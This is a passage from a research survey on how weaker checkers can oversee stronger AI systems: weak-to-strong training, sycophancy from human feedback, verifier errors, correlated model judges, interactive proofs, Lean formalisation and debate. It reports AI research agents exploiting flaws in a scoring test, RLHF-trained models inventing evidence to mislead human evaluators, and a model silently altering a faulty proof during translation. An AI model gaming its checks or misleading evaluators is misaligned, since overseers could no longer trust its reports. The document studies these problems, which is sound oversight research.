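The misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and $\epsilon$ is a remainder. If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit is 0.12 and $\epsilon$ is 0.02, the student's error is at most $0.30 - 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20$. A student that copies every label has no misfit and does no better than the teacher. But disagreement helps only if the student mostly disagrees where the teacher is wrong. Proofs of this kind often assume that the student can represent the true answers exactly, and without such assumptions $\epsilon$ can be large enough to make the inequality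 useless.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) says that most earlier work assumed clean data, whereas real teachers and datasets often share a bias, such as treating an irrelevant feature as a sign of the answer. It proposes training the student a second time on the examples the student is most confident about. The idea resembles the confidence method of Burns and colleagues, and it would presumably fail if the student had become confident in the bias.

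*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) considers how to choose among several weak supervisors. A student may pick up only part of each supervisor's error, so the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one to learn from. In the paper's mathematical model, weighting supervisors by their own errors, ignoring which errors the student inherits, can be worse than the best weighting by an arbitrarily large factor. A checker's measured accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict the model it will produce, just as its average J didn't in the analysis of reinforcement learning.

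Human errors can be very consistent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task on which language models do far better than people. Labels from five annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. If the wrong 40% follow a rule that a model can learn, training on such labels favours a model that reports what the checker believes over one that reports what is true.

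The largest recent gain comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a project at Anthropic. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on small Qwen models and reached a PGR of 0.23 on predicting chat preferences. Nine AI research agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code. A second method worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's own initial predictions, which were much weaker on code.

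As the previous section noted, developers rarely know a checker's error rate for each question. One of the agents' methods addresses this by estimating how likely each label is to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and the strong model's predictions, and then training the student on corrected labels. Its PGR on chat preferences was 0.78. But when Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the improvement was only half a point, which is within the noise. The model's initial predictions on those comparisons were too uncertain for the method to correct many labels.

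The agents also had help that would not be available for a claim no checker could verify. They could not see the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR computed from those labels. They used the scores to decide which ideas to keep, and sometimes to exploit flaws in the test. The result shows that good methods exist for these tasks, but the agents found them using scores based on the correct labels.

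### What human approval rewards

Developers often train chatbots using reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model rates highly. If people prefer responses that match their own opinions, the chatbot can learn to agree with them, a tendency known as sycophancy.

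Sharma and colleagues looked for this incentive in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They described pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature contributed to people's choices. People tended to prefer responses that matched their beliefs. This pattern in the training data shows what training would reward, but not how strongly a chatbot responds to that incentive.

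More recent work suggests that the pattern is real but uneven. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets. It then examines three datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and preferred responses were often most validating where agreement was appropriate. Much of the apparent preference for flattery may therefore be a preference for correct answers, at least when the user is right. In other cases, the pressure to agree varied with the subject, the user's openness and how the data was collected.

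In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens after such training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot responses. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with about two simple tests of their own.

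People then judged the models' answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training. They had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training increased approval by the percentage points shown in the second column but hardly made the answers more correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
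|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people judged 58.5% of the answers wrongly after training, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The other model's programs became harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded correctness directly instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

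The story results are weaker than they first appeared. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable for the model. The reward models didn't see the stories. As a result, neither the model's answers nor its reward could depend much on the truth, and the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. The original study's first author defended the design, pointing out that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but the reviewers reply that those judges had other aids.

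The reviewers repeated the training with complete stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked it to reason first. They used only the reward from chatbot preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but cut the restored text from the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return.

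This correction changes the conclusion for ordinary feedback training, because a model can learn to be right when the checker rewarding it has the relevant information. It matters less for claims above the evaluation ceiling, where the checker lacks that information by definition. But the reviewers' last experiment suggests that even an uninformed checker doesn't always produce the harmful pattern. The reviewers also found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the task descriptions. This puts the figures for programs in doubt but doesn't refute them, because the reviewers did not retrain that model or repeat any of the human evaluations.

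Both studies mainly concern false claims that people accept. A model has a similar incentive when people reject a true claim, because agreeing with them earns more reward than contradicting them. Neither study tested whether a model gave up such a claim.

### Dropped, replaced or presented differently

When a checker rejects a model's correct claim, the model can drop the claim, replace it with the view the checker accepts, or keep it and present it differently. It may also keep the claim unchanged, like the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments that kept giving correct answers their supervisors would have rejected.

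The clearest evidence of replacement comes from Zhu and Kang's mathematical experiments, in which a model learned to give the wrong answers that its checker accepted. But no person believed those answers. The idea that a model would replace a true claim with a human consensus is an inference from the preference data and from students that copied their supervisors' errors.

The same experiments are also the best evidence that models can drop correct answers, because the trained model solved fewer problems than before even with several attempts at each. It must have stopped producing some correct answers, or produced them too rarely to appear in those attempts. Zhu and Kang's result doesn't show whether the model dropped correct answers or replaced them with others, because the checker always supplied another answer for the model to learn.

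The clearest example of a model changing how it presents its answers comes from arithmetic tests by Egashira and colleagues, where Qwen got its correct sums accepted by switching to Chinese. The checker had objected only to the form of the answers, so the experiment doesn't show what a model does when the checker rejects the content.

Chinese models that developers have trained to suppress certain facts are a closer example. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested several of them with 90 questions on censored topics. Some responses contained the true facts, so the models still had the knowledge, though a user who read only the false answers might have concluded that training had replaced it. The models could also classify their own false statements almost as accurately as an uncensored model could.

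Training can push a model in the same direction whether its claims are rejected by a censor, who may know that they are true, or by an honest checker that makes a mistake. The bigger difference between the two cases is probably the kind of claim. Ordinary historical facts may appear in many of the texts a model learns from, but a new proof or finding may appear in none, so it is only an inference that a model would retain such a claim after repeated rejection.

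Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately produced a similar separation. They trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to look for the correct answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. But these models still had to answer correctly whenever "Bob" was absent, so their training favored keeping the knowledge, whereas training with a checker that always rejects a claim does not.

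Feedback training may also widen the gap between what a model states and what it treats as likely. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tests this with 3,600 shopping scenarios in which a product's relevant feature is positive, negative or unknown. It compares an assistant's statements with the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers, and concludes that such training can make assistants more indifferent to the truth. The paper doesn't establish what happens when people reject true claims, but the same comparison could show whether a model has changed its estimate or only its answer.

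Wen, Zhong and colleagues used a probe that had detected deliberately planted faults almost perfectly in another model, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. If a model never had the information to answer a question, as with most of the shortened stories, it has no correct answer for a probe to find. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that training has erased a claim.

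Methods that use no human labels have a different weakness. They look for a distinction that the model already represents prominently, which may not be the one between true and false. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* shows this with a deliberately impossible test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than random guessing. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), every method became less accurate when another feature was more prominent than truth, and sycophancy seemed to do more harm than punctuation or grammatical tense. If training has made the checker's opinion the most prominent feature, these methods could find what the checker believes instead of what the model knows.

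## How can wrongly rejected claims be found?

Suppose a checker rejects 4,000 of a system's 10,000 answers. The record of verdicts looks the same whether all 4,000 are wrong or a few hundred of them are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what developers observe during reinforcement learning is generally not enough to detect the opposite error, in which a checker accepts wrong answers. The same reasoning seems to apply to the correct answers it rejects.

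Identifying a false rejection requires something better than the checker that issued it, such as a mathematical guarantee, an expert, another judge with more knowledge, or a stronger checker that becomes available later. Each finds some kinds of false rejection and misses others.

### Rewriting a correct answer

An auditor who starts with answers known to be correct can find wrong rejections without an expert. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers to mathematical questions in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore wrong.

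Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to four checkers and collected 307,420 verdicts. Some rewrites changed the meaning, to catch false acceptances. Others, such as adding a unit, are harmless only if the checker is supposed to handle them, so Xin reported those results separately and didn't count them as errors. About 2,000 of the reference answers were artificial, because sets and intervals are rare in real datasets. The table shows how many of the equivalent rewrites each checker accepted, with and without the artificial answers. LaTeX is the usual notation for typesetting mathematics.

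| Checker | All reference answers | Real ones only |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Comparison as text, then number, then algebra | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The checkers' scores differ by about 41 percentage points. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but each checker's score covers only the forms it claims to handle, so the comparison isn't exact. On real reference answers, the difference shrinks to 31 points and the top two checkers swap places. Two settings of the same program, Math-Verify, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites.

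Trivial differences in spacing and punctuation caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's errors. In its default setting, for example, it accepted the LaTeX code for one half but rejected the same code followed by a full stop. The second checker in the table never rejected an equivalent answer. It failed only by crashing or returning no verdict. A training run would presumably score those answers 0 as well, but the developers would have to fix a different fault.

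Systems don't produce all the forms equally often, so these figures aren't false rejection rates for real answers. Huang and colleagues found much lower rates for Math-Verify when it graded answers that models had written.

Every rewrite starts from the reference answer, which the checker also has, so the method finds cases where the checker rejects a correct answer because of how it is written. If the reference answer is wrong, the audit will be wrong too. In the divisibility problem, for example, it would treat the incomplete list of four pairs as correct, in any order, and would never test the infinite family that GPT-5 found. One could audit a judge of proofs similarly, by renaming the variables in a proof that mathematicians have already accepted. This would test whether the judge recognises a familiar argument in new notation, but not whether it can follow a new argument.

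### Re-examining a sample of rejections

Experts have to examine the rejected claims to find failures of knowledge. They seldom have time to read them all, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many are correct.

Suppose experts read 200 of the 4,000 rejected answers, chosen at random, and find that 12 are correct. That is 6% of the sample, which suggests that about 240 of the 4,000 are correct. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%, or about 140 to 410 answers.

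The 6% is a share of rejections, like the 38.5% that Xu and colleagues found. If all 6,000 accepted answers are correct, the false rejection rate is 240/6,240, or 3.8%, with a range of about 2.3% to 6.4%. If some accepted answers may be wrong, the experts need to check a sample of those too.

Experts also have an evaluation ceiling. If they can't settle another 18 of the 200 claims, the share of correct claims in the sample could be from 6% to 15%, before accounting for sampling error. Dropping the 18 would probably make the estimate too low, because the claims experts can't settle are likely to include the most novel ones.

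Random sampling is much worse at finding rare errors than at estimating common ones. If one rejection in 1,000 is an important discovery, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. The experts would have to read about 3,000 rejections for a 95% chance. Even if they find no correct answers among 200, the true share could be as high as 1.5%, which is 60 of the 4,000 rejections. They can improve their chances by sampling more heavily from hard questions, but they then have to weight the results when estimating the overall rate.

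Audit results can also be used in training. Moya and colleagues used them to construct a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct responses more likely. In their experiments, including one with a language model, auditing only some of the responses was enough to achieve both.

### Looking where judges disagree

A second judge can narrow the search. Experts then read only the answers that the first judge rejected and the second accepts. Mathematicians working with Ballon and colleagues similarly examined answers on which two judges disagreed. This method misses every correct answer that both judges reject.

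Adding more judges would soon solve this problem if they made mistakes independently. Nine independent judges that are each wrong 30% of the time would all be wrong on the same question about once in 50,000 questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how far real judges fall short of independence. The nine judges were models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, they decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer.

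The judges were each wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and all nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000. Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each two judges were correlated, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. The average correlation was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18.$$

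Adding more judges of the same kind would never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and on 29 of these (9.1%) they were all wrong. A search for disagreement would have missed those 29 pairs. On another 22 pairs, the judges disagreed but none of them had the right answer, which brings the total that no judge got right to 51.

Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped, because two models from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than two from different ones. The three most correlated pairs of judges were all from different developers. Asking the judges to reason before answering increased the correlation. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs it judged, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but identifying the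 best judge requires the correct answers.

Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the judges were scored against the majority human answer. But the judges were also worth only 1.99 independent votes on paired chatbot responses with fixed correct answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a similar result for ten open models, which were worth 3.51 independent judges even when they all agreed.

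The effect of polling models on accuracy depends on the task. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in truthfulness from polling on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation. By contrast, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement among different models to choose the best of 12 candidate solutions, and on one benchmark this beat a single-model judge by 9.6 points. The results may differ partly because some tasks have more possible wrong answers than others, so wrong answers are less likely to match. Two wrong answers to an open mathematical problem, for example, rarely do.

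A finding that contradicts the consensus is probably closer to the unfavourable case. If every judge has learned the same textbook view, they will all reject the finding for the same reason, so their agreement is hardly better evidence than one verdict.

### How many expert labels can a weaker judge replace?

A weak judge can make a better model look worse. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more. The judge marks answers correct when they match its own and wrong when they don't, so it gives A 95 points and B 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens on such questions when the models get everything right that the judge does, and more.

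Experts can correct the judge's scores by labelling a small random sample of answers. If the judge accepts 60% of a large set of answers, and in the small sample the experts accept 64% and the judge 59%, the corrected score is 60 + 5 = 65%. The five-point difference shows that false rejections outnumber false acceptances, but not which rejections are false. Dorner and colleagues asked how many expert labels the judge's verdicts can save in this procedure and any other that gives an unbiased estimate.

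The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the verdicts and the truth, which measures how much an acceptance or rejection tells us about whether the answer is correct. With an unlimited supply of verdicts, each expert label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without them. High agreement with the truth doesn't guarantee a high correlation. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of its answers at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time. The correlation is 0, so the verdicts add nothing to the expert labels.

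The theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Then $\rho^2$ is at most 1/2, so the verdicts can at best double the value of the expert labels. For example, a hundred labels plus a million verdicts are worth no more than 200 labels.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 10 of them wrong. A judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 10 mistakes. The most useful judge with 10 mistakes rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so even this judge is wrong in half of its rejections. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.495, and each expert label combined with the judge's verdicts is worth 1.98 labels used alone. The verdicts are less useful if some of the judge's 10 mistakes are wrong answers it accepted.

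The proof assumes that answers are sampled at random, that each is scored as either right or wrong, and that the estimate uses only the verdict on each answer and, where available, the expert's label. Dorner and colleagues point out that the factor of two can be exceeded when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with a factorisation. Dividing the questions into groups before sampling might also help somewhat.

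In the experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. The judges were GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GPT-4 on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses. The value of the expert labels more than doubled only when the judges graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts increased the savings, but still didn't double the value when the evaluated model was among the strongest. These models are now old, but the theorem applies equally to newer ones because it depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's.

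Later work makes better use of expert labels but still needs them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's scores using the share of correct answers it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects, and quantifies the remaining uncertainty. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trains a probe on the judge's internal activity. With the same 256 human labels, the probe outperformed methods that corrected the judge's verdicts, mainly where something irrelevant had distorted those verdicts. Using internal activity relaxes one of the theorem's assumptions, but a probe works only on the kind of data it was trained for, and these tests concerned human preferences, not new discoveries.

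### When a minority knows better

Sometimes a few people know that a claim is true, but the majority rejects it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a vote that can recover the minority's answer. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

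Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% say yes. They expect most people to agree with them and predict 85% yes on average. The 40% who say no know that others will make the mistake, and they predict 60% yes. The average prediction is

$$0.6 \times 85\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 75\%.$$

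"Yes" got 60% of the votes, but "no" got 40% when people expected only 25%, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Giving more weight to confident voters would not have helped in the actual survey, because people on both sides were about equally confident.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where most predictions were close to an even split and so gave the method little information.

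The results for art are the most relevant to surprising claims. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Reviewers of an unusual proof may be in a similar position, since each of them knows that most such proofs are wrong.

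The method has done less well with language models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code-review items, and the surprisingly popular answer was right about one percentage point less often than the majority answer. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that, in their model of the problem, the rule gives the correct answer no larger an average lead than majority voting does. They suggest that language models have less of the systematic bias that the rule corrects in people. That seems inconsistent with Kohli's results, which show a great deal of shared error. Another possible explanation is that a group of models trained on similar texts seldom includes a minority that is right when the majority is wrong. Ai and colleagues also propose an inverse version of the rule, which beat majority voting in their tests.

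Even with ideal voters, the method can only find the answer best supported by what the voters know. Doctors asked about the cause of ulcers in 1970, before Warren had noticed the bacteria, would have had no evidence for the right answer, so there would have been no informed minority to find. A false theory with a few followers could even win if the other voters had expected it to have none. The method has the same problem with a new proof by an AI system until at least some of the voters have understood the proof.

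## Can a strong system prove its claim to a weaker checker?

Audits and votes assess the system's claim as it stands. But a system that has found something true can often help a weaker checker confirm it by answering questions and supplying evidence. Computer scientists have studied such exchanges, called *interactive proofs*, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted *prover* makes a claim, and a weaker checker questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it.

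A procedure of this kind needs two properties. It has *completeness* if an honest prover can get a true claim accepted with high probability, so false rejections are rare. It has *soundness* if any prover, however capable, has only a low probability of getting a false claim accepted, so false acceptances are rare.

### Two balls and a colour-blind checker

Suppose a colour-blind checker has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a prover claims that their colours differ. The checker puts the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A prover who sees the colours can always answer correctly, while one who sees no difference has to guess and has a $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, chance of being right ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore give the checker good reason to accept that the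 colours differ, even though she cannot see the difference.

This works because she knows the right answer to each question, even though she doesn't know whether the claim is true. But the test shows only that the prover can tell the balls apart, which is slightly less than the claim. A prover who had noticed a scratch on one ball would also pass.

Ten rounds may be too few for a surprising claim. If only one such claim in 1,000 is true, about half of the claims that pass ten rounds are true, compared with 99.9% of those that pass twenty.

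People also make mistakes when they check, which the classical theory ignores. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for such mistakes in a protocol that rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so a true claim has to pass every round. If the colour-blind checker records each swap correctly 95% of the time, an honest prover gets through 10 rounds only 60% of the time, and adding rounds makes this worse. Under a more tolerant rule that requires at least 17 correct answers in 20 rounds, the honest prover passes 98% of the time and a guesser about 0.1% of the time, provided that the checker's mistakes are independent.

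The same idea works for some large calculations. To check a claimed product $C$ of two matrices $A$ and $B$, the checker picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and tests whether $A(Br) = Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, each test catches the error with probability at least 1/2, so five independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1/32. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each test takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion.

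Random checks are much weaker when only one of the possible checks would reveal the error. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc give the example of a conference schedule that has to meet 200 requirements and violates one. Checking twenty requirements at random will miss the violation about 90% of the time. Ordinary proofs are similar, because they can have a single bad step among hundreds of good ones.

Balcan and colleagues point out that a prover told which step is faulty can replace that step and resubmit until the checker accepts the argument. If a checker accepts 5% of faulty arguments, it has a 95% chance of accepting at least one of 59 independent faulty attempts, so a low average error rate does not make it sound.

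### Proofs that nobody has to follow

Lean and other proof assistants rely on a small program, the *kernel*, to check every inference. A weaker checker has to trust the kernel but doesn't have to understand the argument.

A system might still try to cheat, for example by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* guards against this with a program that compares the submitted statement, and every definition it depends on, with a trusted copy. The program also rejects extra axioms and replays the whole proof through the kernel. The benchmark's makers then need to trust only the kernel, this program and the isolated environment it runs in.

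Soundness is therefore excellent, but completeness is not. A correct argument may rely on a standard result that Lean's mathematical library lacks, and the system must then prove that result too. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle, the system that proved Erdős problem 728, failed to formalise two other papers on Erdős problems after tens of hours. The *LeanMarathon* system formalised all seven target theorems from those papers in about 27,000 lines of Lean. So the lack of a Lean proof is only weak evidence against a claim.

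The kernel also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One Lean version omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false. Lean could then accept a disproof, and a checker who trusted the disproof would reject a true theorem. Another version states only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

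In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur in translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. An agent using GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025, produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of the statements, but two judging models accepted only 57.7% of the 227 translations as faithful. People then reviewed the 67 well-formed translations that the judges had rejected and found that 54 were wrong and 13 were faithful, so about a fifth of these rejections were mistaken.

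Most of GPT-5.2's rejections of translations by newer models were false. It accepted 83% of the translations by each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's model from September 2026. A review found real errors in only 4 of the 54 well-formed translations by these models that GPT-5.2 had rejected, and attributed most of the other rejections to GPT-5.2's mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that did the review, so it was partly assessing its own work. But the researchers had validated the review against human labels, and Lean proved that nine pairs of translations with different grades were equivalent.

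Some mismatches between a problem and its formal statement can be detected without a judge. If a problem has only one answer, and Lean accepts a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 5, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) used this test to flag faulty statements. Two model judges had both called 17 of these statements faithful, but changed their verdicts when told about the conflicting answers.

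Another precaution is to settle the wording of a statement before anyone has a proof of it. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements, of which contributors have corrected 291. Automated attempts to prove or disprove the statements help find errors, because when an attempt succeeds, the statement usually contains a mistake. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a statement already in this collection, so OpenAI could not have worded it to suit the proof.

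Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof wrongly factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. The model corrected the mistake without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, one estimate uses four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues claim that Lean has not checked the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong.

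Translators seem to conceal errors more often than they create them. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts examined Lean translations of steps in students' proofs. They judged 22 of 117 translations of incorrect steps unfaithful, compared with 18 of 1,038 translations of correct steps. A common cause was the translator correcting an error to make the code compile.

Whether this matters depends on what the checker wants to know. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes a translation that preserves the statement from one that also preserves the argument. Preserving the statement is enough to establish that a theorem is true. Someone still has to compare the translated statement with the original claim, since Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical language. But a statement is usually far shorter than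 its proof, so that person has much less to check.

### Strategies and findings

A checker who can't understand a strategy may still be able to test it by playing games. Suppose a new strategy wins 55% of games against the old one. The checker needs about 600 games to have an 80% chance of accepting it and only a 5% chance of accepting a strategy that is no better. If the new strategy wins 51% of games, the checker needs about 15,000. When running that many games is impractical, the checker will often reject small but real improvements.

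Playing out a strategy tests the whole strategy against the opponents it meets. It doesn't show which moves were good or whether a better opponent could win. Outside games, a plan for a company or an epidemic may get only one trial, and luck affects the result. A simulation allows more trials, but as Eigner and colleagues note, its results describe the model as programmed. A good strategy that exploits something the simulator leaves out will fail in the simulation.

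An argument can't replace data for an empirical finding, because it can only show what follows from facts the checker already accepts, and those facts may be compatible with both the claim and its denial. The first study of bacteria in ulcer patients was compatible with both, and doctors needed a trial to settle the question. Even the colour-blind checker relies on data, since she runs a small experiment each time she hides the balls.

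A system can still help by proposing an experiment that the checker can run and that would give a different result if the claim were false. True findings won't pass if nobody can run such an experiment yet. Eigner and colleagues likewise say that their checking tools don't cover claims that need validation against data.

### Debate between models

A claim that a chess move wins must hold against a vast number of replies. If two strong players play the position out, the checker only has to watch one game, because the opponent will choose the reply most likely to refute the claim. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed applying this idea to arguments. One model defends a claim and another attacks its weakest step. The defender breaks that step into smaller ones, the opponent picks the weakest of those, and they repeat this until a judge rules on a single small step.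 If each step splits into ten, six choices reduce a million-step argument to one step.

In experiments with human and model judges, debate led to more accurate verdicts than a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, note that most such studies record only whether the verdict was right, not whether the judge found the flaw. A judge who rejects a bad solution for a bad reason may reject a good solution for the same reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore published solutions with errors marked by experts, so that later experiments can test whether judges find the flaws.

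Debate also has a problem when neither side can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose a debater falsely claims that a very large number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into a million ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime, but may be unable to find the false assertion without factorising the number, which could take centuries. In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test instead, but many claims have no such test.

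The judge will accept false claims if it accepts every argument in which nobody can locate a flaw, but rejecting long arguments on a general suspicion of a flaw will make it reject true claims that have long proofs.

The prover-estimator protocol, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, gives the opponent an easier task. The prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the *estimator* gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach one that a person can judge. An estimator that suspects one flaw among 100 steps no longer has to find it, because it can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the probability that the whole argument is correct is then only $0.99^{100}$, or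 about 37%. If a dishonest prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it will struggle to show that any of these estimates is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, but only if the conclusion is *stable*, meaning that it doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. If a correct proof has 100 steps, all of them certain, and an estimator gives each step 99%, the estimator is off by only one percentage point per step. The prover may be unable to demonstrate so small an error, but the whole argument then looks more likely to be wrong than right. Many mathematical proofs are long chains in which every step has to hold, so they could run into this problem and are often better suited to Lean.

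### Answers that stand until someone finds an error

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) says an answer has *critique-resilient correctness* if no opponent can show a specific error that a checker with limited time can confirm, such as a counterexample or a wrong line of algebra. The checker judges only the errors that opponents claim to have found and never has to approve the whole answer.

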